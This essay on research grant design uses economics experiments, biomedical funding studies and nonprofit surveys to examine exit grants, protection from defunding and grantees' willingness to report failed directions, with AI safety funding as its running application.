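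Nearly finished papers are the easiest work to save. Brittany Charlton of Harvard had a paper on stillbirths among lesbian women ready to submit and feared it might never be published. Diana Greene Foster, at the University of California, San Francisco, had early findings about abortion bans but hadn't published the data when the grant ended. A few weeks of an author's time can save work at this stage, if the author hasn't started another job.

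Data can be much harder to save. Sarah Whitton of the University of Cincinnati had paid participants for blood samples and then had no money to analyze them. A few more months of funding would have been enough to finish the analysis. But Katie Biello of Brown University pointed out that a clinical trial gives no information unless researchers follow the participants to the end, so three extra months of funding in the middle of a two-year trial would achieve very little.

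The end of funding can also interrupt long series of measurements. Almost 1,000 scientists in ecology, evolution and marine science answered the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey*, and respondents reported disruption to long-term monitoring programs. Researchers can't go back and collect a missed year of data, such as a bird count. An AI safety group that tests each new model has a similar problem, because companies withdraw old models, and a model that nobody tested in time may no longer be available.

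Other people can't use a project's code and test sets without instructions, and files on a paid cloud account may disappear when the organization stops paying. Code and test sets also lose value quickly as AI improves. A test that separates good models from bad ones today may be too easy in a year, so releasing a rough version now is better than storing a perfect one. Tests for dangerous abilities are an exception, since publishing them could help someone misuse a model or let companies train on the answers. The departing team should give those tests privately to another group that will keep them secure.

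Relationships are the hardest thing to maintain when funding ends. Adana Llanos of Columbia University had spent years earning the trust of patients and community groups and had enrolled about 200 of a planned 960 women with cervical cancer. She called the cancellation a betrayal of the participants. An organization can preserve its contacts' names and phone numbers, as the Center for AI Policy's former employee did with its documents, but a congressional aide who trusted a particular lobbyist has no reason to trust a stranger who has the lobbyist's notes. A personal introduction works better, but someone must still be around to make it.

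| What is unfinished | If everyone leaves at once | What two or three months of pay could save |
|---|---|---|
| Paper close to completion | may never appear | most of it |
| Data waiting for analysis | unused, sometimes spoiled | the main results |
| Trial or series of measurements | incomplete, sometimes worthless | little, unless another group continues it |
| Code and test sets | hard for others to run | a usable copy with instructions |
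| Contacts and trust | mostly lost | a few introductions |
| Trainees' projects | no supervisor and no income | time to find another place |

The estimates in the table are judgments, but one respondent to Mastej and colleagues described a case that fits the last row. After a stop order ended a graduate training program, the university's staff spent two months searching for other money to support its students and found enough to cover the summer.

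The cost is modest because only some of the staff need to stay. Keeping two people from the five-person group for three months would cost about $60,000, or 5 percent of a two-year grant of $1.2 million. Suppose the group has spent six months and $300,000 on an unpublished study that would be worth that amount if published. Spending the $60,000 then breaks even if it raises the chance of publication by 20 percentage points. The money would be wasted on a study that nobody would read, so the funder should ask for a short list of what is worth finishing before it agrees to pay.

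Money alone may not keep the people who know the work best, because they are likely to have the best offers elsewhere and will start getting them as soon as the news is out. Paying part of their last salary when the handover is complete would give them a reason to stay. A funder can also ask grantees to release code and short write-ups every few months during the grant, so that a sudden departure loses a few months of work rather than two years.

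Some unfinished work needs a new person to take it over more than it needs extra time. Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, estimated that losing federal money had set his lab's research back by a decade. At 60, he thought he probably couldn't make up the loss, and he wanted a younger scientist to take over the empty lab and continue his work. He didn't expect that to happen soon because Harvard had frozen hiring, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). An AI safety funder that leaves a topic for its own reasons is often better placed than Harvard was to find a successor, since it probably knows which other groups could take on the code, the data and perhaps one of the people, and it can pay one of those groups to do so.

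## Does protection from sudden defunding make researchers bolder?

Researchers who fear losing a grant may avoid work that could fail. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that without strong data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. The method worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

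In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story but suspect it is unusual. Many researchers would have followed the reviewers' advice, and few people hear about those who ignored such advice and lost their labs. If protection from sudden defunding leads more people to take such risks, exit grants and long notice periods do some good even for grantees that never need them.

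### A known method and a new one

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what kind of contract gets people to try new methods. The paper is mostly about company managers, but its model also fits researchers and their funders. The model has two periods, which could be two years of a grant. Each year, a researcher chooses a known method or a new one, and either produces a useful result or doesn't.

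Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35 percent chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year. Otherwise it never succeeds. These odds come from a game in Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2011), a draft paper that tested the model.

If 100 researchers use the known method for both years, they can expect to produce 100 results. If all 100 start with the new method, 35 succeed in the first year and again in the second. The other 65 go back to the known method in the second year and produce 32.5 results on average. The total is 102.5, so trying the new method is slightly better overall, even though it produces only 35 results in the first year instead of 50.

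The funder sees the results but not which method each researcher used. If it pays for every result equally, the new method earns a researcher only 2.5 percent more, which may not make up for the extra effort of learning it. If it pays only for second-year results, the new method earns 35 percent more, because the 100 researchers can expect 67.5 results in that year instead of 50. In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging new methods pays nothing for early success and rewards later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is unlikely to work, the contract may even pay for an early failure, since failing is then good evidence that the researcher tried it.

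Few grantees get bonuses, but renewal can serve the same purpose if the funder overlooks poor early results and judges later ones strictly. This is hard with a series of short grants. Manso found that short-term contracts always cost more than a long-term one for encouraging new methods, and that sometimes they cannot work. A funder that makes one-year grants could partly solve this by building a reputation for patience. The funder also has to tell researchers how they are doing, because a new method is only worth trying if they know when to give it up.

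### When to promise not to stop

Now suppose the funder ends support after a failed first year, and researchers care only about how many results they produce themselves. With the known method, 100 of them can expect 50 results in the first year. Half of them keep their funding and produce another 25, for a total of 75. With the new method, they can expect 35 results in the first year and another 35 in the second, for a total of 70, so the threat of losing the grant makes the known method the better choice.

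The funder can give the freed money to other teams. Suppose each new team has a 52 percent chance of a result, compared with 50 percent for a researcher who has given up on the new method. Under the threat of defunding, researchers choose the known method and produce 75 results, and the 50 replacement teams add 26, for a total of 101. If the funder promises both years of support, researchers choose the new method and produce 102.5. The promise is worth making, although after each failure the funder would do slightly better by breaking it.

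If the funder made the promise and then broke it, it would get 103.8 results, the most of any option. But it could do this only once, because later researchers wouldn't trust its promises. The commitment therefore has to be one the funder can't easily escape, such as a signed agreement or a public policy it has kept before.

The case for promising is fairly narrow in this example. If the replacement teams had a 60 percent chance of success, the threat would yield 105 results, more than the promise, even though it made everyone cautious. Manso also found that protection is the wrong policy when researchers are more tempted to do very little than to play safe. The threat of termination then gets them to work, and the funder should end projects more often than the results alone would justify. Many AI safety researchers could earn more elsewhere, so laziness is probably a smaller danger among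 them than caution, but a funder may know of exceptions.

### Lemonade stands and the threat of termination

In the game that used these odds, 30 people chose to look for gold in a known mountain, look in an unexplored one, or stay at home. Each played under several pay schemes. Twenty-four tried the unexplored mountain when paid a share of the second period's gold only, nine when paid a share of the gold from both periods, and three when paid a fixed wage. Ederer and Manso calculated that an employer using an ordinary profit share would have to offer 27 percent instead of 10 percent to make the unexplored mountain worth trying.

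*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), the published version of the paper, describes a harder experiment. Each subject ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe from more than six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and said the manager had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there usually did badly at first.

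Ederer and Manso randomly gave subjects one of five contracts. For two groups who were paid only for the second half of the game, the game would end after ten periods if their profits by then were below 800 francs, the game's currency. One group would then get nothing, while the other would get 250 francs. Someone making 100 francs a period would have earned 500 in the second half, so the payment replaced about half of what that person lost. The payment works like an exit grant that the funder promises at the start.

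| Contract | Choices of a new location, periods 1–10 | Subjects at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | about 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | about 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | about 80% |
| The same, with a threat of termination | 47% | about 45% |
| The same, with a threat and a payment | 59% | about 65% |

The threat cut exploration from 82 to 47 percent, slightly below the rate for people who shared in profits from the start. The payment raised it to 59 percent, reversing about a third of the drop. Risk-averse people reacted most strongly to the threat. Those who faced it without the payment explored less and were less likely to find the school.

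The evidence that the threat does harm is stronger than the evidence that the payment helps. The last column leaves out anyone whose game ended early, which was 18 percent of the group facing only the threat and 27 percent of the group that also had the payment. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at their locations after the first ten periods, the threat still did clear harm, but the benefit of the payment was small enough that it could be due to chance. The payment's effect on exploration was only just statistically significant.

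The result also depends on the 800-franc target, which subjects could reach by following the old manager's advice. If they could have reached it only by finding a better location, the threat of termination might have pushed them to explore. A funder that ends support for teams with no publications discourages bold work as the experiment did, because teams can easily meet that standard with safe papers. Ending support for teams that only repeat old work might instead encourage bolder research.

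People on the fixed wage could fail without losing anything, yet they found the school less often than those paid for how they did in the second half. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, while the other group spent 31, and only 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent. Protection seems to work best when people also have a reason to succeed later. General support that a funder renews whatever the grantee does gives protection but not that reason.

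The participants played a game for about an hour and earned $24 on average. The payment of 250 francs was worth $2.50. Losing a job or a visa is much worse, so a real threat could have a larger effect. But researchers usually care more about their question than participants care about a lemonade game, and some, like Capecchi, will take the risk anyway.

### Howard Hughes scientists

The best-known evidence from real research comes from comparing two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. NIH usually funds projects with defined aims, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds individual scientists and lets them change direction without asking permission. In the 1990s most of the institute's appointments lasted five years, though junior scientists got three and senior ones seven.

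The institute was also lenient at first. About 15 percent of the scientists lost their appointment at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that recent achievements affected the decision at the second review but not noticeably at the first, which is close to the contract Manso recommended. Scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of phase-down funding, which let them look for other money without closing their labs.

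Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. They dropped people who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

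The appointments led to an estimated 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The scientists also changed topics more than the prize winners did. The subject keywords on their papers from before and after the appointment overlapped about 10 percent less.

They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper, after adjusting for each paper's age. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier work, because if the committee had simply chosen more talented people, there should have been fewer failures. But these scientists published 39 percent more papers overall, so the proportion that failed may hardly have changed. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different calculations. The change of topics is still better evidence of boldness than the number of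 failures.

The main reason for doubt is that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not choose scientists at random. Universities nominated them and an expert panel picked the best, some of whom may have been about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, who would have made a better comparison group. Comparing scientists' output before and after their appointments can't correct for the panel's ability to spot people who are about to do their best work.

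Howard Hughes scientists also had more money than NIH-funded scientists, and they published no more papers per dollar. The prestige of the appointment may also have attracted better students. The blog Nintil called the effect perhaps too good to be true, and questioned whether a program for such a narrow elite could work on a larger scale. Azoulay and colleagues were also unsure how easily the program could grow.

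Even if the whole program made people bolder, this study can't show how much the phase-down contributed, because every appointee had the same promise of two more years, along with a long term, freedom to change topics, detailed feedback and a gentle first review. Following the scientists who lost their appointments wouldn't answer the question. There were fewer than 30 of them, and the phase-down would mainly affect the choices of people who were still funded and knew they had it to fall back on. To measure its effect, a funder would need to randomly promise some grantees a long phase-down and others a short one, then compare what they chose to work on.

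The gains came slowly, which is a problem for funders that give short grants. The Howard Hughes scientists published no more top papers than the prize winners for about three years, and pulled ahead only after four or five. A typical AI safety grant would have ended before then. AI research can move much faster than biology, since many experiments take days, but a team that switches to an unfamiliar subject still needs time to learn it.

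### Longer grants, tenure and renewal

NIH-funded researchers have good reason to fear losing their grants if they do bold work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 rounds of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. It used the papers from each grant to measure risk in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth.

| What counted as risky | Difference in renewal rate |
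|---|---|
| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Work that displaced earlier research | 11.1 points lower |
| A change from the scientist's own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic far from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points lower |

The penalty for risky grants at renewal was larger for new investigators, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. Part of the penalty may be sensible, because some of the grants with extreme results had failed and a funder has good reason not to renew those. But when NIH did renew risky grants, inventors cited the resulting papers in patents more often than papers from safer grants. This suggests that NIH was holding risky work to too high a standard.

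Longer grants appear to change researchers' behavior only slightly. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed 4,175 American professors, who imagined receiving a grant of random size and length, from $100,000 to $2 million over two to ten years. They picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. A grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the chance of picking any given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

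The professors didn't value extra time very highly either. On average, they would have given up about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer. Only about 3 percent of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, though those who did resembled the others in grants and publications. A bigger weakness is that the survey asked about hypothetical grants, and professors might respond differently to real ones.

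A professor without tenure can lose the job even with years left on a grant, so more grant money doesn't make bold work safe. Staff at an AI safety nonprofit usually have no tenure either, but their jobs depend much more directly on the grant. A longer grant therefore gives them more job security and may affect them more than it did untenured professors, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Tenure protects researchers more strongly than any grant. In *Tenure and research trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed more than 12,000 American researchers in 15 disciplines and found that after getting tenure, they did more novel and risky work but produced fewer highly cited papers. These changes came around the year of tenure even for researchers who reached it at different career ages, so growing older is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

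Howard Hughes scientists took new directions and produced many more top papers, while newly tenured professors took more risks but produced fewer. Better selection and more money could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Howard Hughes scientists still faced a demanding second review, while tenured professors keep their jobs whatever they publish. That explanation would fit the lemonade experiment, in which people did best when they could fail early but had to perform later.

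### What protection costs in projects never started

Promising to tolerate failure also changes which projects funders will support. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), investors who make this commitment encourage entrepreneurs to experiment but become less willing to fund the riskiest experiments. A bold project is often worth starting only because the investor can stop after a cheap first test. Without that option, it may no longer be worth starting.

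Suppose a grantmaker can choose between two projects, each costing $200,000 in the first year and $1 million in the second. The bold project has a 10 percent chance of a good first year, after which the second year's work would be worth $6 million. The safe project has an 80 percent chance, but its second year would then be worth only $1.5 million. If either project's first year goes badly, finishing the work would be worth $300,000, much less than it costs.

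If the grantmaker can stop funding after the first year, the bold project has a 10 percent chance of a $5 million gain. That is worth $500,000 on average, or $300,000 after subtracting the first year's $200,000 cost. If the grantmaker has promised to fund the second year regardless of results, it also has a 90 percent chance of losing another $700,000, which lowers the project's expected value to minus $330,000. The safe project is still worth funding under the same promise.

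| What the grantmaker promises | Bold project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$300,000 | +$200,000 |
| An exit grant of $100,000 after a bad first year | +$210,000 | +$180,000 |
| The second year, whatever happens | −$330,000 | +$60,000 |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that competition can make this worse. If entrepreneurs strongly prefer patient investors, every investor may promise patience to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the boldest projects. This remains a possible outcome in the later version of the paper, *Innovation Policies* (2017). It is less likely in AI safety, where grantees are less able to choose among funders. But a single large funder could have the same effect if it promised long support to every grantee and then became more cautious about whom it chose.

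Studies of funded projects alone can miss this downside. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies were more innovative when their venture capital investors had a record of continuing to fund struggling businesses. All these companies had gone public, so the sample leaves out the bold companies that patient investors refused to fund, and the result is compatible with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument. The Howard Hughes comparison has a similar limit, because it covers only people the institute chose.

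The cost of protection depends on how much the funder promises. In the example, an exit grant of $100,000 would fund the team for six months at its first-year rate of spending, and the bold project would still be the better choice. Suppose the team fears sudden closure so much that it would propose the safe project without this promise. The grantmaker would get an expected $210,000 with the promise and $200,000 without it. An exit grant above about $110,000 would cost more than it gained, unless the money also saved unfinished work or spared the staff serious harm.

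An exit grant can therefore give researchers some of the protection in Manso's model while leaving the funder free to stop funding them. The lemonade payment results suggest that such a grant would restore only part of the boldness researchers lose under the threat of defunding. The grant can affect a team's choice of project only if the team knows about it in advance, as with founders deciding whether to start an organization.

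Funders can also limit their losses by paying in stages, as ARIA did. The option to abandon a project becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013). Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, consider staged grants an effective way to get researchers to use money productively. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a string of shorter grants with milestones can provide the benefits of long funding. Its example is the Human Genome Project, which took over a decade but produced useful intermediate results throughout.

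The genome project suits staged funding unusually well, because anyone could count how much of the genome it had read. Capecchi, by contrast, had little to show until his method worked. At an early review of a project like his, the funder can reasonably ask whether the team has given its new method a fair test, but should expect that finished results may still be years away.

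## Do grantees tell funders when a direction has failed?

A funder reviewing a risky project gets most of its information from the team. The team has to notice that its method isn't working, then decide whether to tell the funder and whether to publish the failure so that other researchers can avoid the same mistake. Different incentives affect each of these steps, so a grant that encourages one may do little for the others.

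### Noticing, reporting and publishing

Research usually fails gradually, because the results are weak and someone can always think of one more experiment. A team will notice sooner if it wrote down beforehand which result would make it stop, and if its members know what they would do next. People whose jobs or visas depend on a method have good reason not to examine closely whether it works. The end date of a project grant helps, because a team that wants a renewal has to ask itself what it has achieved, while a team with general support can put off that question for years.

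Whether the team then reports the failure depends mostly on how it expects the funder to respond. A team that reports a failure may get advice or permission to change the plan, but its organization can also lose a grant, as in the earlier example of three research lines. The grantmaker may not want to hear about the failure either, because they recommended the grant.

Publishing a failed result mainly benefits other people. Suppose a group spends $10,000 on a month of a researcher's time to write up a method that didn't work, and the report stops two other groups from spending $100,000 each on the same idea. The field saves a net $190,000, but the group that wrote the report is $10,000 worse off and has given its other funders a reason to doubt it.

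Funders don't set a good example of disclosing failures. In a survey of foundations, 42 percent said they shared little or nothing publicly about what wasn't working, and a third of chief executives reported pressure from their boards to withhold information about failures, according to Associations Now's *The Value of Sharing Your Failures* (2018). Some foundations share their grantees' worry. The head of a community foundation, which has to raise its own money, feared losing donors' trust, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says*.

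### What nonprofits tell their funders

Most of the survey evidence comes from American nonprofits outside AI safety. It covers how comfortable they feel raising problems with funders, which is easier to ask about than the problems they have withheld.

In 2015 the Open Road Alliance, which gives emergency money to projects in trouble, commissioned telephone interviews with 200 funders and 200 nonprofits. *Foundations Don't Know What They're Risking* (Winkelstein and Whelpton, 2017) reported that 77 percent of funders thought their grantees were comfortable asking for more money after an unexpected setback, but only 60 percent of nonprofits said they were. Most funders also said such requests did not affect later grants, but grantees believed they did.

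Nonprofits seemed to become more guarded after they got the money. While applying, 60 percent felt comfortable discussing what might go wrong, but only 52 percent did after the award. With 200 respondents, part of that drop could be chance. Winkelstein and Whelpton found the drop puzzling because trust should grow over time, and suggested that grantees may feel bound by the agreement they have signed. Grantees may also be more guarded because they have to explain any problem they report, whereas listing risks in an application makes them look careful.

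The survey was about bad luck, such as a flood that washed out part of one grantee's half-built road. A grantee can report a flood without admitting a mistake, so the share who would willingly tell a funder that their main idea was wrong is probably lower than 52 percent. Funders rarely make that admission easier by asking. Michaels and Winkelstein wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that about three quarters of funders didn't ask applicants about risks, and that only 28 percent of nonprofits had a procedure for telling funders about problems.

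Grantees also believe funders prefer good news. *What Nonprofits Need*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, cites a Nonprofit Finance Fund survey in which 54 percent of nonprofits were comfortable talking to funders about expanding their programs, but only 6 percent thought funders were open to discussing debt.

*Nonprofit Challenges* (Buteau, Brock and Chaffin, 2013) reports a survey of 121 nonprofit leaders for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a foundation research group. Only 52 percent thought their funders knew about the challenges their nonprofits faced. Leaders who felt able to be open were much more likely to think so. One leader said that nonprofits feel a need to "gloss over problems" in applications. Another complained that foundations always ask how a program will continue without them, which forces applicants to give "some answer that really isn't true".

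Little seems to have changed since then. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed foundation and nonprofit leaders in August and September 2025 for *A Sector in Crisis* (2026). Almeida (2026) reports in *Foundations Think They Are Helping. 93 Percent of Nonprofits Disagree* that 93 percent of foundation leaders thought their foundation understood its grantees' challenges well, but only 54 percent of nonprofit leaders agreed.

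| Belief | Funders | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees are comfortable asking for extra money after a setback (2015) | 77% | 60% |
| Grantees can find that money elsewhere if the funder refuses (2015) | 63% | 35% |
| Foundations understand their grantees' challenges (2025) | 93% | 54% |

These gaps matter most when an organization may have to close. The Decelerator, a British group that helps charities with endings, often hears leaders say they are considering closure but aren't ready to tell their funders. It also hears funders say they learn of endings too late to help. The Decelerator's *Closing Chapters, Opening Futures* gives no figures for how often either happens. It advises leaders to approach the funders they trust most before deciding whether to close, and not to rule out a funder that recently turned them down, because some will pay for a good closure.

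This advice is risky for a leader whose organization has little in reserve. Telling a funder in month 18 of a two-year grant that the organization might close could persuade the funder not to renew, which would make the closure certain. The advice is much safer to follow if the funder has already promised to respond to an early warning with a final grant.

### Does unrestricted money make grantees more candid?

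Many funders believe that general support makes grantees more open. In *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) interviewed leaders of 24 foundations that gave more multi-year general support than usual, and nearly all stressed trust. One said grantees and funders need "breathing room for mistakes, for honest conversations".

Grantees emphasized other benefits. In the same study's survey of 212 nonprofit leaders, those who had received multi-year general support most often mentioned being able to plan (66 percent), focus on their work (30 percent) and invest in staff (26 percent). Trust may also come before the money, since nearly a third of program officers, the foundation staff who handle grants, said they considered their relationship with a grantee when deciding whether to offer this kind of support. If funders give it to the grantees they already trust, those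 grantees will be more open on average even if the money has no effect on openness.

The Ford Foundation comes closest to a before-and-after test. Funders commonly ask grantees to rate from 1 to 7, "How comfortable do you feel approaching the Foundation if a problem arises?", as in Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Funder-Grantee Relationships*. Ford's grantees rated it below the typical funder on this question, according to its *In our Grantee Perception Report, there's room for improvement*. From 2016 Ford committed at least 40 percent of its grantmaking to a program of five-year general support and money for strengthening organizations. Ford's staff wrote in an article for the Center for Effective Philanthropy that its overall ratings had improved markedly by its next survey.

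But Ford also simplified its procedures and tried to change how its staff treated grantees, and staff thought this change in culture mattered most. Hewlett Foundation's *Grantee Perceptions* reports a correlation between largely unrestricted grants and a range of good ratings, but this doesn't show that the grants caused the ratings. Even a clear rise in grantees' comfort wouldn't prove that they had disclosed more failures.

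How candid grantees are may depend more on their contact at the funder than on the type of grant. *Working Well With Grantees* (Buteau and Buchanan, 2013) found that the program officer had more influence than the foundation on how comfortable grantees felt about raising a problem. In the Paul Hamlyn survey, grantees whose main contact had changed in the past six months gave lower ratings on most measures. A five-year grant may therefore do little for candor if the grantee's contact changes every year.

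Multi-year general support probably increases trust, but none of these studies measured candor directly. A funder could measure it by hiring an outsider to ask grantees, in confidence, which directions they had abandoned, and then checking how many of those the grantees had disclosed to the funder. As a first step, the funder could compare the share of abandoned directions disclosed under general support with the share disclosed under project grants, though it would have to account for trust that existed before the grants.

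### Public admissions in AI safety

The best-known admission of failure in AI safety came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was one of the first to work on the problem. In December 2020 it announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, by which it meant that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main focus. MIRI had kept most of this work private, so outsiders couldn't have discovered the failure themselves, and other researchers learned little about what had gone wrong.

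MIRI had enough financial security to be frank. Most of its funding was unrestricted, including a two-year grant of $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy had made that spring, so it had well over a year to find a new plan. In May 2021 it announced its largest donation ever, about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor. The admission evidently didn't deter every donor, but cryptocurrency prices were close to a record high, which may have mattered more than anything MIRI had written.

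Redwood Research made a narrower admission in 2022. It had tried to train an AI system to continue stories without ever describing an injury, by searching for examples that fooled the system and training it on them. Redwood wanted extremely high reliability and reported that it had fallen well short. Its report was more useful to other researchers than MIRI's statement because Redwood explained what it had tried and what it would do differently. Open Philanthropy, which had given Redwood general support, continued to fund it.

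In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team had tested whether the tools helped detect harmful requests, and a much simpler method did better. It made this research a lower priority, without ruling out a return to it. The researchers had no outside grant to lose, and they moved to other interpretability work at the company.

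In all three cases, the team could give up a method without losing its income. This fits the theory that general support or a salary makes failure easier to admit. The openness of ARIA's programme director, who could move the £18 million elsewhere, fits it too. But these teams were also well known, and a respected team can expect people to treat a failed project as an honest attempt, whatever kind of grant paid for it.

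A list of public admissions also leaves out teams that did not disclose their failures. Suppose 50 teams with secure funding and 50 with insecure funding each have a project fail. Twenty of the secure teams publish the failure and all get new funding, while only one insecure team publishes and it closes. An outsider would see that 20 of the 21 teams that published were funded again and conclude that admitting failure carries little risk, though the 49 silent insecure teams may have been right to think that publishing would ruin them.

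Funders know about many more failures than the public does. If one in ten of the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants failed, there would be about 82 cases, compared with the three above. To learn how much admitting failure hurts a grantee, a researcher would need to know which grantees reported the failure themselves and what the fund did next.

### When people avoid what a donor dislikes

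Fear of losing money can also affect which subjects people raise. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal from several topics, a participant whose comments now appear without a name acknowledged "a chilling effect from my decisions". The participant based this on a critic's reading of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, hadn't intended the effect, and promised to try to reduce it. The critic offered to report further chilling effects by private message if doing so wouldn't make them worse.

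The exchange was about the funder's own staff, and the evidence for the effect was one critic's impression. It doesn't show that any grantee hid a failure. But grantees learn much of what a funder wants from casual conversations with its staff. Habryka said he picked up most of Open Philanthropy's discouragement of his work on new grant programs this way. If staff become guarded, grantees have to guess what the donors will tolerate, and may guess too cautiously.

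A study of economists provides better evidence that people do this. In early 2025, news organizations reported that US agencies were screening research for flagged words such as "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". For *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so a change in what they write shows up quickly.

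Rohner and colleagues compared papers by how much the authors' universities relied on federal research money. After the lists appeared, the share of papers that used flagged words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the less dependent ones. That is a large fall, since only about 11 percent of papers used the words this way. About half of it came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, which suggests that economists were changing what they studied as well as the words they used.

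Fewer than one in five US papers acknowledged federal funding, and leaving those papers out gave a similar result. Rohner and colleagues therefore think self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do. Even economists without a federal grant may have been protecting their universities or their own chances of a future grant.

The result is somewhat uncertain. The main estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), though a simpler version of the comparison met it. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of by the whole team, the fall was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance. The fall is also measured relative to less dependent universities, where the use of these words may have risen slightly.

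More importantly, these economists were avoiding topics that a government disliked, which is different from concealing that a project hasn't worked. The study is most relevant to ideas that never appear in any report to a funder. If AI safety researchers react the same way to a dominant donor's known dislikes, they will drop some ideas before proposing them.

### Rewarding teams that stop

IVAR's *How funders are navigating risk* reports that some funders tell new grantees they want to hear bad news, and that one of these funders acknowledged that sharing it isn't always easy for a grantee. But a grantee can't tell whether the funder is sincere. A promise about money is more convincing, and the amount matters.

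Suppose a team is halfway through a two-year project grant and realizes that its method has failed. If it keeps quiet, it will get 12 more months of pay and perhaps a 10 percent chance of another two-year grant, which adds an expected 2.4 months. The table compares this with what the team could expect if it told the funder.

| What the team does | What the funder does | Expected months of pay |
|---|---|---|
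| Keeps quiet | Lets the grant run to its end | 14.4 |
| Reports the failure | Ends the grant immediately | 0 |
| Reports the failure | Pays a closing grant of six months | 6 |
| Reports the failure | Lets the team spend the balance on a new project, with a 40 percent chance of renewal | 21.6 |

On these numbers, a closing grant greatly reduces the money grantees lose by being honest, but they still lose some. It works better for people who can find other jobs. If they receive the six months' pay as a lump sum and start equally well-paid work two months later, they earn 16 months' pay within a year. Many engineers could do this, but an office manager or the director of an organization known for the failed idea might not be able to.

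The closing grant saves the funder money. If the team costs $50,000 a month, $600,000 remains at the halfway point, so the funder can pay $300,000 to close the project and spend the other $300,000 elsewhere. The funder has to promise the closing grant at the start, as with any exit grant meant to change a team's choices. The lemonade experiment weakly supports promising a payment in advance, but its participants didn't have to admit a failure.

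Paying people to stop could also end good projects too early. A team that is bored or has a better offer might declare failure and take the money, and a scientist like Capecchi might have given up before his method worked. The funder can make teams less likely to declare failure too readily by paying part of the grant only after the team publishes a clear account of what it tried. It can also reduce the temptation to abandon a promising project by making the payment smaller than the value of continuing.

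Another proposal is to keep reports of failure away from the people who decide on renewal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can We Talk?* calls it reckless for most nonprofits to tell supporters about all their challenges, and recommends confidential surveys run by outsiders. These surveys work well for general complaints, such as a funder being slow to reply, but badly for a specific failure in a small field, where a funder could identify an unnamed team because no one else works on its method.

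Separation also withholds information that a funder needs, because the people deciding whether to pay for two more years of a method should know if it has failed. A funder with very few grantmakers would struggle to keep the two jobs apart anyway. It would do better to use the reports openly and change what it rewards, for example by asking every renewal applicant which work they stopped, when they first had doubts, and how long they took to act. A team that stopped a failing two-year project after three months should get credit for saving the other 21 months.

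The most promising remedy is to fund the same people for their next project (the last row of the table). This gives a team a reason to notice failure as well as report it, because stopping sooner leaves more money for the new idea. But the funder gets none of the unspent money back, and some teams fail because they aren't very good. The funder therefore needs to judge how the team worked, including whether the idea was reasonable at the start and whether the test was fair. This is harder than counting results, and grantmakers may be too generous to people they know.

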